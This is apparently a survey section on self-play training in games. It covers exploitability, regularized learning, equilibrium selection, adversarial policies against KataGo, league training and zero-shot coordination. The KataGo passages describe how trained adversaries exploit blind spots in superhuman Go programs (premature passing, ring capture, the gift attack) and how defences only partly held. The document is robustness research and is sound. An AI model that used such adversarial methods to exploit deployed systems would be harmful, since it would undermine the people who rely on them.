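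Mistakes are a plausible explanation, because one wrong action in the opening rounds can prevent a policy from recognizing a copy of itself. In the 2017 preprint of the study, Knight and colleagues suggested that recognition might become brittle as noise increases. They left tests with more noise, mutation and more than two policies at a time to later work. They also reported another trained policy, based on a table of recent moves, that opened by defecting and then cooperating. It then played tit-for-tat with partners that had opened the same way and defected against everyone else.

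## Training runs in games that can be solved exactly

Game-playing programs usually learn with neural networks from sampled play, a setting that the theorems in the earlier sections mostly do not cover. If a game is small enough, researchers can train such a program and then calculate exactly how far it is from equilibrium. Most of this work uses two-agent zero-sum games with hidden information, such as poker. Agents in these games usually have to randomize, so the games rarely have a strict equilibrium.

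### Measuring exploitability

Suppose agents 1 and 2 use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ in a zero-sum game. Let $B_1$ be the most that any policy could earn on average in agent 1's role against $\pi_2$, and $B_2$ the most that any policy could earn in agent 2's role against $\pi_1$. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define exploitability as

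$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}.$$

Exploitability is the average payoff of a worst-case opponent that plays each role half the time, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, suppose agent 1 plays heads with probability 0.9 and agent 2 plays heads with probability 0.5. No opponent can gain against agent 2, but an opponent that always plays tails wins an average of 0.8 per round from agent 1, so exploitability is 0.4.

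The formula requires an exact best response. If researchers train an attacker instead, its winnings give only a lower bound on what a best response would win, because the attacker may miss a weakness. Matches between trained programs are even harder to interpret, since A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

The exact calculation takes a lot of computation when information is hidden. An attacker has to choose one action for each information state, meaning everything it has seen and done so far, although many hidden positions may be consistent with that state. The calculation weights these positions by how likely the tested policy makes them, and works backwards from the end of the game. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that does this in under two minutes for games with 6 to 27 million information states, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, a common benchmark in earlier work.

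### A pull towards a reference policy

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, studied an update called magnetic mirror descent. In each situation, the agent chooses its next policy by

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,q_t(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\tfrac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)\Bigr\}.$$

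The first term is the expected payoff, where $q_t(a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$. The second is a penalty for differing from a reference policy $\rho$, also called the magnet, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The third keeps the new policy close to the current one, with step size $\eta$. The function $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$ is zero when two policies are equal and grows as they diverge. The solution is

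$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\bigl[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q_t(a)}\bigr]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is multiplicative weights, under which the agents' small deviations $a$ and $b$ from one half in matching pennies circle the equilibrium ($da/dt=b$, $db/dt=-a$). A uniform reference changes these equations to

$$\frac{da}{dt}=b-\alpha a,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=-a-\alpha b.$$

Each agent's equation now includes its own deviation with a minus sign, so each agent corrects its own error and the circles shrink. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a step size of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 0.5% per update instead of growing by about 0.5%.

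Sokota and colleagues proved that in one-move zero-sum games the policies converge exponentially fast if the step size is small enough relative to $\alpha$. They extended the proof to sequential games for a special representation of policies. They have only experimental evidence that the ordinary version, which updates each situation separately, converges.

However, the policies generally converge to an equilibrium of the penalized game rather than the original. Suppose that in matching pennies agent 1 wins 3 instead of 1 when both play heads, and agent 2 loses 3. At equilibrium, both agents then play heads one third of the time. With a uniform reference and $\alpha=0.1$, agent 1 converges to playing heads with probability 0.346 and agent 2 with probability 0.323. With $\alpha=1$, the probabilities are 0.466 and 0.311. A larger $\alpha$ stabilizes learning but moves the final policies further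 from the original equilibrium.

Moving the reference during training can remove this bias. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) describes Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) as the same update with a reference that periodically resets to the current policy. R-NaD is the method behind DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego at master level. In the modified matching pennies with $\alpha=0.1$, a single reset after the agents have settled brings both probabilities to within about 0.001 of one third.

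### Seven methods in five games

Many researchers believed that ordinary reinforcement learning in self-play fails in games with hidden information, and developed methods based on game-theoretic algorithms instead. Rudolph and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared four such methods with three generic policy-gradient methods.

Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) approximates fictitious play with neural networks. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) repeatedly trains a best response to an equilibrium mixture of earlier policies. ESCHER builds on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which reduces regret separately in each information state and uses the average policy. The fourth method was R-NaD. The generic methods were magnetic mirror descent; proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy; and PPG, a variant of PPO.

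The games were Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player, and four games on a 3×3 board: Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, Dark Hex and an "abrupt" version of each. Players of the board games cannot see their opponent's pieces. In the abrupt versions, a player who tries to play in an occupied cell loses the turn.

For every combination of game and method, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then ran the best five settings again with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO was uncompetitive in most.

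The table gives exploitability for PSRO and for two exact solvers that store a separate entry for every information state. A value of 1 means a worst-case opponent always wins.

| Game | Information states | PSRO, best tenth of settings | PSRO, median setting | Fictitious play, 512 iterations | Discounted CFR, 512 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.79 or less | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.0004 |
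| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.80 or less | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.0004 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 0.72 or less | 1.00 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.75 or less | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.0010 |

Dark Hex is an exception because its first player has a deterministic policy that always wins. PSRO found an equilibrium there in some runs but not in others with the same settings.

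Magnetic mirror descent did much better than PSRO but remained far from equilibrium. In a separate check of their implementation, Rudolph and colleagues estimated its exploitability at about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, though the true values may be higher. An opponent that gains 0.14 per game wins 57 per cent of games if there are no draws.

Direct matches gave a similar ranking. Rudolph and colleagues report that magnetic mirror descent won an average of 0.09 to 0.30 per game against NFSP, 0.19 to 0.52 against ESCHER and 0.28 to 0.49 against PSRO, depending on which game was played. The three generic methods stayed within 0.03 of one another.

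### What the older belief got right

The older belief holds for self-play without regularization, where nothing stops the cycles. Most implementations of PPO already include an entropy bonus, which acts much like a pull towards a uniform reference policy. Rudolph and colleagues found that exploitability was lowest on average with an entropy coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven widely used libraries range from 0 to 0.01, which suits single-agent tasks, where randomness mainly serves exploration. Earlier comparisons may therefore have tested PPO with an entropy bonus too small to stop the cycles.

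The comparison gives the generic methods some advantages. Their default entropy coefficient, 0.05, came from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent in such games, while most of NFSP's defaults came from an example for the much smaller Leduc poker. The search changed most settings by no more than a factor of eight in either direction, so it could have missed good settings outside that range. Rudolph and colleagues had predicted the result and say that readers should scrutinize their tuning, so they published every run. They also gave PSRO up to 20 times more training per best response, which made its results worse.

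Preliminary experiments suggested that every method would keep improving beyond 10 million steps, so the ranking could change with longer training. Four of the five games are also similar to each other, and the study left out many variants of NFSP, PSRO and CFR. The study is strong evidence that plain policy gradients can compete, but weaker evidence that they are best.

### Equilibria with the same value

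Exploitability is zero at every equilibrium, so it cannot distinguish between them. Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibria, which form a line. The game is played with a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. The first player can check or bet one more chip, and a player who faces a bet can call or fold.

At equilibrium, the second player always calls with a king and calls with a queen one time in three. If the first player has a jack and checks, it loses 1. If it bets, it loses 2 against a king. Against a queen it loses 2 a third of the time and wins 1 otherwise, which averages zero. The two cards are equally likely, so betting also loses 1 on average.

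Bluffing with a jack therefore doesn't lower the first player's average payoff against this opponent, and at equilibrium the first player can bluff with any probability from 0 to 1/3. Other choices have to change with that probability. For example, the first player must bet three times as often with a king as with a jack, or the second player could take advantage. The first player's average payoff is −1/18 in every equilibrium.

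Leal compared several solvers that start from uniform policies and use exact values. In Kuhn poker, R-NaD ended with a bluffing probability of 0.180, and CFR+, a faster version of CFR, ended with 0.068. The bluffing probability is 0.201 in the equilibrium with the highest entropy averaged over all information states. Leal also generated 180 random matrix games, each with many equilibria. R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium in every game where both methods converged, while CFR+ ended at lower entropy in 94 per cent of games. Leal concluded that the algorithm, not the random seed, determines which equilibrium is reached, but these solvers are deterministic, so the seed could not have affected the result.

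In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) ran a version with random seeds and also tested whether a designer can choose the equilibrium. The experiments used Kuhn poker and four matrix games. Three of the matrix games add "safe" actions, which always earn the value of the game, to a core like matching pennies, and the fourth duplicates an action. In each game, a single number describes the selected equilibrium, such as the probability of bluffing with a jack in Kuhn poker.

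| Game | Maximum-entropy equilibrium | Result with a uniform reference | Mean error with a chosen reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.201 | 0.183 | 0.0056 |
| One safe action | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.0010 |
| Two safe actions | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0003 |
| Duplicated action | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.0005 |
| Asymmetric game with a safe action | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.0290 |

For the last column, Leal set the initial reference to one of nine requested equilibria per game, then let it reset to the current policy as usual. The mean error over all five games was 0.007, and the median exploitability was below 0.0001.

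To separate the effect of the reference policy from that of the starting policy, Leal started agents in Kuhn poker at a bluffing probability of 0.05 with a reference at 0.30, and they ended at 0.300. When Leal swapped the two values, the agents ended at 0.050. Reward could not have caused either move, because every equilibrium earns the same reward.

### The projection rule

Leal's proposed rule is that learning selects the equilibrium closest to the reference, measured by KL:

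$$\sigma^{*}=\arg\min_{\sigma\in\mathcal N}\mathrm{KL}(\sigma,\rho),$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the set of equilibria. In sequential games, the distance weights each information state by how often play reaches it. The idea is that the payoff term dominates when the pull is weak, so it keeps the policies near the equilibria. Among the equilibria all payoffs are equal, so even a weak pull decides. With a uniform reference, the distance is a constant minus the entropy, which is why the rule then selects the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

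Take matching pennies with one safe action that always pays zero. Agent 1 can play the safe action with any probability $s$ at equilibrium, as long as it plays heads and tails equally often. If the reference gives heads, tails and the safe action probabilities $\rho_H$, $\rho_T$ and $\rho_S$, minimizing the distance gives

$$s=\frac{\rho_S}{\rho_S+2\sqrt{\rho_H\rho_T}}.$$

A uniform reference gives 1/3, as in Leal's runs. A reference that puts 0.6 on heads and 0.2 on each of the others gives about 0.22.

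Leal tested 75 references that were not equilibria, and the results differed from the rule's predictions by 0.012 on average. Part of this error came from using a single number to describe policies that were not quite equilibria. When Leal used the nearest equilibrium to each policy instead, the average difference fell to 0.004. The rule remains a conjecture, supported by experiments in small games.

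The result for Kuhn poker, 0.183 instead of 0.201, looks like an exception. *The Curvature Shadow* (2026), also by Leal, attributes the gap to a flat peak in entropy. If entropy falls short of its maximum by $\delta$ and the peak has curvature $\kappa$, the bluffing probability is off by about $\sqrt{2\delta/\kappa}$. In Kuhn poker $\kappa$ is about 4, so a shortfall of only 0.00065 is enough to explain the gap of 0.018. The gap shrinks towards zero as the pull weakens.

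### Badly placed references and large steps

A fixed reference that is not an equilibrium keeps pulling the policy away from equilibrium. Leal measured the resulting gap at 0.08 to 0.25, using the sum of what both agents could gain, which is twice exploitability as defined above. In one Kuhn poker experiment, reducing the strength of the pull from 2.0 to 0.35 narrowed the gap from 0.25 to 0.085. Reducing the strength further to 0.25 left the pull too weak to stabilize learning, and the gap rose to 0.195. Resetting the reference avoids this trade-off, but the final policy may not preserve a preference that the reference specifies only vaguely. A reference that simply favoured cautious actions led to a bluffing probability of 0.115, although the rule predicted 0.029.

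The default step size of 1.0 caused a less visible problem. In the game with one safe action, median exploitability reached 0.0007, which looks like successful convergence, but the probability of the safe action varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Exploitability could not reveal this variation because the runs scattered along equilibria that all have zero exploitability. In an earlier version of the study, one seed had landed near the predicted value by luck. With a step size of 0.25, the runs agreed to three decimal places.

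Even with the smaller step, steering failed near the edge of the asymmetric game's equilibrium set. A target of 0.32 led to about 0.19, a different equilibrium. This failure accounts for most of that game's error in the table.

The choice of equilibrium still matters against opponents that make mistakes. The steered Kuhn policies all earned the game's value to within 0.00014 against a best-responding opponent, but against an opponent that folds too often, their payoff changed steadily with the bluffing probability. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* reports that such differences had an effect below 0.02 in every game.

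### Better estimates and different starting positions

Two papers from May 2026 changed other parts of self-play training. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) examines noise in estimates of an action's advantage. PPO usually estimates the advantage from the rewards and predicted values along a sampled game, so random actions later in the game add noise even if the value predictions are perfect. In a single-agent task, this noise fades as the policy becomes more deterministic, but agents at a mixed equilibrium keep randomizing, so the noise persists.

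Suppose agent 1 in matching pennies plays heads, and agent 2 then chooses without seeing it. If agent 2 plays heads and tails with equal probability, the true advantage of heads is zero, but the standard estimate is 1 or −1, depending on what agent 2 plays. Fan and Farina instead train a network to predict the value of each action from the full state of the game, including hidden information, and average these values over the probabilities of future actions. The policy still receives only the information a player would have. With perfect predictions, the estimate in this example is zero.

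This estimator reduced exploitability by more than 15 per cent compared with the tuned policy-gradient baselines in Liar's Dice, Abrupt Dark Hex and Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, and used about 5 per cent more computation. In Dou Dizhu, a three-player card game, the resulting program beat PerfectDou, the previous best, by an average of 0.152 points per game. It also beat the poker program Slumbot by 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a reported uncertainty of 19 thousandths. These last two results come from direct matches, which do not measure exploitability.

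In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) changed where training games begin. They made Kuhn poker and the card game Goofspiel harder to explore by requiring agents to walk across a grid to the square for their chosen action. An agent that took one wrong step could not reach its square in time and forfeited. Since the walking affects only which card-game action is taken, exploitability can still be calculated exactly.

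Standard self-play in Goofspiel stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6 when each walk took 10 steps. With 20 steps, exploitability stayed at about 6, which Lanier and colleagues describe as no meaningful learning. When they started some or all training games from positions in 1,000 recorded games, exploitability fell much further. The recorded players walked correctly but chose their cards at random, so the recordings gave the agents access to positions without showing them good strategy. In the formula for costless deviations, the new starts made $d(s)$ positive in situations the agents had rarely reached, so reward could affect their choices there.

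These starts can also change the equilibrium. In a game built to show this, agent 2 acts without seeing agent 1's move, so its best response depends on how often agent 1 makes each move. If every training game begins after that move, the recordings fix these frequencies, and agent 2 learns to respond to them instead of to agent 1's own frequencies. Exploitability settled above 0.7. Lanier and colleagues largely removed this bias by starting half the games normally and telling the agents which kind of start each game had. They saw little sign of the bias in Kuhn poker and Goofspiel.

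They also tried a different reference policy, proposed in *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026), which is a network whose parameters are a moving average of the learner's own recent parameters. *EMAgnet* reports that this reference led to lower exploitability than a uniform one in several benchmark games. If Leal's findings carry over, changing the reference could also affect which of several equally good equilibria training reaches.

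### How far the small games carry

In all of Leal's games, reward brought the policies to the set of equilibria, and the algorithm determined which one they reached. The same should hold in larger games, because reward gives no basis for choosing between policies that earn the same amount. Steering is less likely to be as precise there. Leal's games have 2 to 12 information states, the updates used exact values instead of sampled play, and the largest network had fewer than 800 parameters. Steering also requires a reference equilibrium, which designers of a large game usually don't have.

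Sampling matters most for off-path choices, which are those in situations that play does not reach. An exact solver can visit every information state in each update. A program that learns from its own games is directly shaped by reward and the pull toward the reference policy only in situations that arise in those games. Elsewhere, its behaviour depends on the network's initial parameters and on what it has learned in similar situations.

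Rudolph and colleagues argue that playing well in a game like Leduc poker requires precise probabilities in a few recurring situations, whereas a large game requires reasonable play in a vast number of situations that training never visited. Their own games have millions of information states and are closer to the large games in this respect. In Stratego, Dou Dizhu or no-limit poker, an exact best response is infeasible to compute, so researchers have to look for weaknesses by training attackers.

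## Trained adversaries against superhuman Go programs

Researchers look for weaknesses in a Go program (the victim) by freezing it and training an opponent (the adversary) solely to beat it. The adversary's win rate is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. To tell a specific weakness from a general lack of skill, researchers also check how much computation the adversary needed and whether it loses to players the victim beats easily.

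Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, describe an earlier use of this test on simulated humanoid robots. Those agents were below human level, so more skilled agents might not have had the same weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which they expected to be unusually hard to exploit.

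### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate each side's chance of winning. It then searches promising sequences of moves, applying the network to the resulting positions. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

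The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. It first trained against early versions of KataGo without search, then against stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Trained with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo, it won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing when that could change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

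A second adversary was trained against the repaired program, with 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This attack also worked on the original KataGo, but human amateurs could beat the adversary. The adversary won every game when KataGo did not search, 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, 82 per cent at a million and 72 per cent at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture.

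Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But a Go expert on the team learned the adversary's attack from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the same attack to beat several more programs.

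### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks, which had received more of this training, and two other defences. In the first, they trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and the adversary then trained against the updated KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can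 relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained this program by self-play until it reached the level of top human players.

| Defence | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
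| Nine rounds of adversarial training | ring, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | ring, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new adversary that won 81 per cent of games when the victim used 512 visits won only 4 per cent when the victim used 4,096. But 512 visits are already enough for superhuman play, and training this adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the victim. Training the final adversary of the nine-round series took 26 per cent.

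All but one of these attacks captured a ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, but these differences matter little to a human defender. Most of the adversaries started as copies of earlier ring attackers, which partly explains the similarity. However, the new adversary in the nine-round test learned a ring attack after starting from an early version that did not yet use rings.

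The exception is the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, predicting that it will capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead survives.

### Why the mistake survived self-play

Three explanations compete: self-play rarely produces rings, the network generalizes wrongly from ordinary groups, or the search does not look far enough ahead.

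KataGo's error is in its network's evaluation of the position, though search affects whether the program detects the error in time. More search reduces the adversary's win rate, but KataGo still lost most games at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move. A comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defence experiments, suggested that some of the newer attacks work because the collapse is too many moves ahead for the network to predict. The gift attack, however, exploits a mistake only two or three moves deep.

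Putting rings into a tiny fraction of games stopped the original adversary, which supports the missing-experience explanation. But if missing experience were the whole explanation, practice with some rings should also have protected KataGo against similar ones. In the nine-round experiment, each new version usually beat all the earlier adversaries when it had at least 16 visits, yet further training still produced an adversary that beat the last version.

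*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks trained on the same million human games, one purely convolutional and one that also contained transformer layers. Both played the original ring adversary from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70 per cent of games against the convolutional network and 24 per cent against the mixed one. Neither network had learned by self-play, so the mistake can arise without it. Since the training games were the same, the difference in results must come from how the two designs generalize.

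The mixed network may still be vulnerable, because nobody trained a new adversary against it. The vision transformer lost only 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but it lost 78 per cent to an adversary trained against it, even when the transformer used far more search.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu attributes KataGo's mistakes with ring-shaped groups to their rarity in the training data, which leads the network to apply rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. A group survives if it encloses two secure empty points, called eyes. One rule of thumb is that an eye is usually insecure if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, but this can fail when the group forms a loop. Wu reports that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of the known problem positions correctly, but that there are too many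 possible combinations to cover by hand.

The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might have either one or two bugs that adversarial training could fix, or so many errors that a new adversary could always find another. The results so far fit the second possibility better. Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fix the remaining weaknesses, but in their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

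The KataGo project has since released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that they misread complicated fights less often. They may still be vulnerable to a newly trained adversary, as the earlier vision transformer was.

### A costly mistake that self-play did not punish

A mistake loses few self-play games if the situation where it happens rarely arises. If a ring of stones decided one self-play game in 100,000, a copy of KataGo that learned to judge rings correctly would win at most one extra game in 100,000.

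Both sides also use the same network in self-play, so if one wrongly treats its ring as safe, the other probably does too and doesn't try to capture it. Correcting the mistake therefore gained KataGo almost nothing in training, much less than it would gain against the adversary.

KataGo's flaw resembles the untested threats in the ultimatum game, but those threats can be part of a Nash equilibrium. Two copies of KataGo are not in equilibrium, since either could raise its win rate from about 50 to 97 per cent by switching to the adversary's policy. The flaw did KataGo little harm in training, where self-play failed to find that policy.

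Self-play probably missed the ring-capturing attack because training changes a policy gradually. Apart from this attack, the adversary plays so badly that amateurs beat it, so a version of KataGo that moved partway towards its style would lose more games before it won any by capturing rings.

### Training against a league

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to find such deviations while training AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The training used a league of three kinds of agent. Main agents play against themselves and all past players, with more games against those that beat them. Main exploiters train only to beat the current main agents. They are much like Wang and colleagues' adversary, except that the main agents keep learning. League exploiters look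 for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Both kinds of exploiter periodically restart from a policy that imitates human players.

DeepMind (2019), which developed AlphaStar, explains why ordinary self-play can miss good strategies. Some strategies take longer to learn, so agents abandon them for a dominant strategy before they become effective, and the abandoned strategies then look even weaker. An exploiter can keep working on such a strategy because it only has to beat the main agents.

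In a simplified experiment, plain self-play reached a strength rating of 1,519, almost the same as the 1,540 reached by mixing self-play with games against past players. However, its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for methods that kept playing past versions. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the mixture raised the main agents' rating to 1,824.

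The full league had twelve learning agents, each using 32 specialized processors for 44 days, and produced almost 900 players. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players on the game's official server, where it played anonymously. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not directly measure how well people could exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites published games in which strong players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies, such as an early attack with gun turrets. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt the league, the exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. The exploiters may simply have become too weak to find its weaknesses. Huang and colleagues then gave some exploiters specific strategies, including ones the main agent had rarely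 used. These exploiters found more weaknesses, and the resulting program won 35 of 65 games against four professionals.

Both Go studies suggest population methods, including PSRO, as a possible defence. The evidence for these methods is mixed, because PSRO did much worse than plain policy gradients in the small board games that researchers could solve exactly.

### Other games since 2024

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program on a two-player strategy game with hidden information by having it play only its current self, without a league. It ranked first in ten consecutive weekly standings and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The version they deployed averages the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand updates, partly to preserve good responses to opponents that no longer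 appear in self-play.

The strongest human played 256 games against the same frozen program without finding a reliable way to win. But people had also used KataGo for years before a trained adversary revealed the ring attack. Straka and colleagues did not report a comparable test.

Adversaries trained in other games have had results similar to those in Go. *VGC-Bench* (2025) tested four programs for competitive Pokémon, the strongest of which had trained by fictitious play and could win games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Adversaries trained for 3 million steps beat all four in nearly every game. In *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026), adversaries won over 90 per cent of the time against Street Fighter agents whose training had both sides learning with PPO. These agents are less capable than KataGo, so their failures are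 weaker evidence than KataGo's about whether skill brings robustness.

Training an adversary takes a lot of computation, and each one usually exploits only one weakness. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an alternative called MADRID, which searches for a varied set of game situations where a fixed policy makes mistakes. It needs no further training, but an opponent may not be able to bring about the positions it finds.

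The test also has to change when a game is not zero-sum. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), adversaries trained to minimize their partner's reward collected no coins, so every partner scored zero regardless of its policy. The paper's remedy is to restrict adversaries to policies that would be sensible with some possible partner. These adversaries found real weaknesses, and agents that trained against them became more robust.

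## Pairing agents with strangers and with people

An agent can also fail with a partner who wants the same outcome, if the two have learned different ways of reaching it. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give a minimal example. Two agents each press button A or B, and both receive 1 if they press the same button and 0 otherwise. Suppose many teams learn this game in separate self-play runs, and half settle on each button. Every team scores 1, but if two randomly chosen teams swap partners, the new pairs agree only half the time and score 1/2 on average.

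Equilibrium theory correctly predicts that each team ends at one of the two strict equilibria, but not which one. Even a policy from a strict equilibrium can fail with a stranger, because an agent that always presses A gets no reward with a partner that always presses B.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a set of policies in which any two can cooperate successfully. An adaptive policy can belong to several conventions.

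### Measuring cross-play

To measure cross-play, researchers train several teams separately, swap their members and compare the scores. Let $J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2)$ be the average score when the first agent comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two runs as

$$\mathrm{XP}(\pi_i,\pi_j)=\tfrac12\bigl[J(\pi_i^1,\pi_j^2)+J(\pi_j^1,\pi_i^2)\bigr].$$

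The scores for all pairs form a grid with the self-play scores on its diagonal. If the diagonal scores are much higher than the rest, the teams rely on conventions that strangers do not share.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an early measure of this kind, joint-policy correlation, which quantifies how far independent learners have overfitted to the agents they trained with. In their experiments, agents in grid worlds collected apples or tagged each other with light beams. The agents overfitted more when they saw less of their surroundings. Lanctot and colleagues proposed PSRO as a remedy, but warned that responding only to an equilibrium mixture would overfit to that equilibrium in general-sum games, so they kept some probability on every earlier policy.

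### Private codes in Hanabi

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) describes the rules. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and the team tries to play each colour in order from 1 to 5. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared tokens to point out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or rank. Each card played correctly scores a point, up to 25, and the team scores zero if it makes three wrong plays.

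Because hints are scarce, teams do better if a hint conveys more than its literal content. For example, a team may learn that naming a card's colour also means "play it now". Many other codes would work as well, so separate runs can learn different ones.

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with SAD, which was a leading self-play method for Hanabi at the time. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with one another. One agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

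### Other-play

The 2020 study illustrates its remedy, other-play, with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match once in nine attempts on average, for a mean reward of 0.11. If both pulled the tenth lever, they would get 0.9 every time.

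Other-play changes self-play as follows:

1. The designer lists every relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, these are the reorderings of the nine equal levers. In Hanabi, they are the 120 permutations of the five colours.
2. At the start of each training game, each agent receives its own random relabelling.
3. The agents then learn from their shared reward as usual.

If $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings, the agents now maximize

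$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J\bigl(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\bigr).$$

An agent that always pulls the third lever now has a partner whose "third lever" could be any of the nine, so its average reward is only 1/9. The 0.9 lever stays the same under every relabelling, so training converges to it. Both agents pulling that lever was already a strict equilibrium of the original game, and other-play selects it because separately trained agents can all find it.

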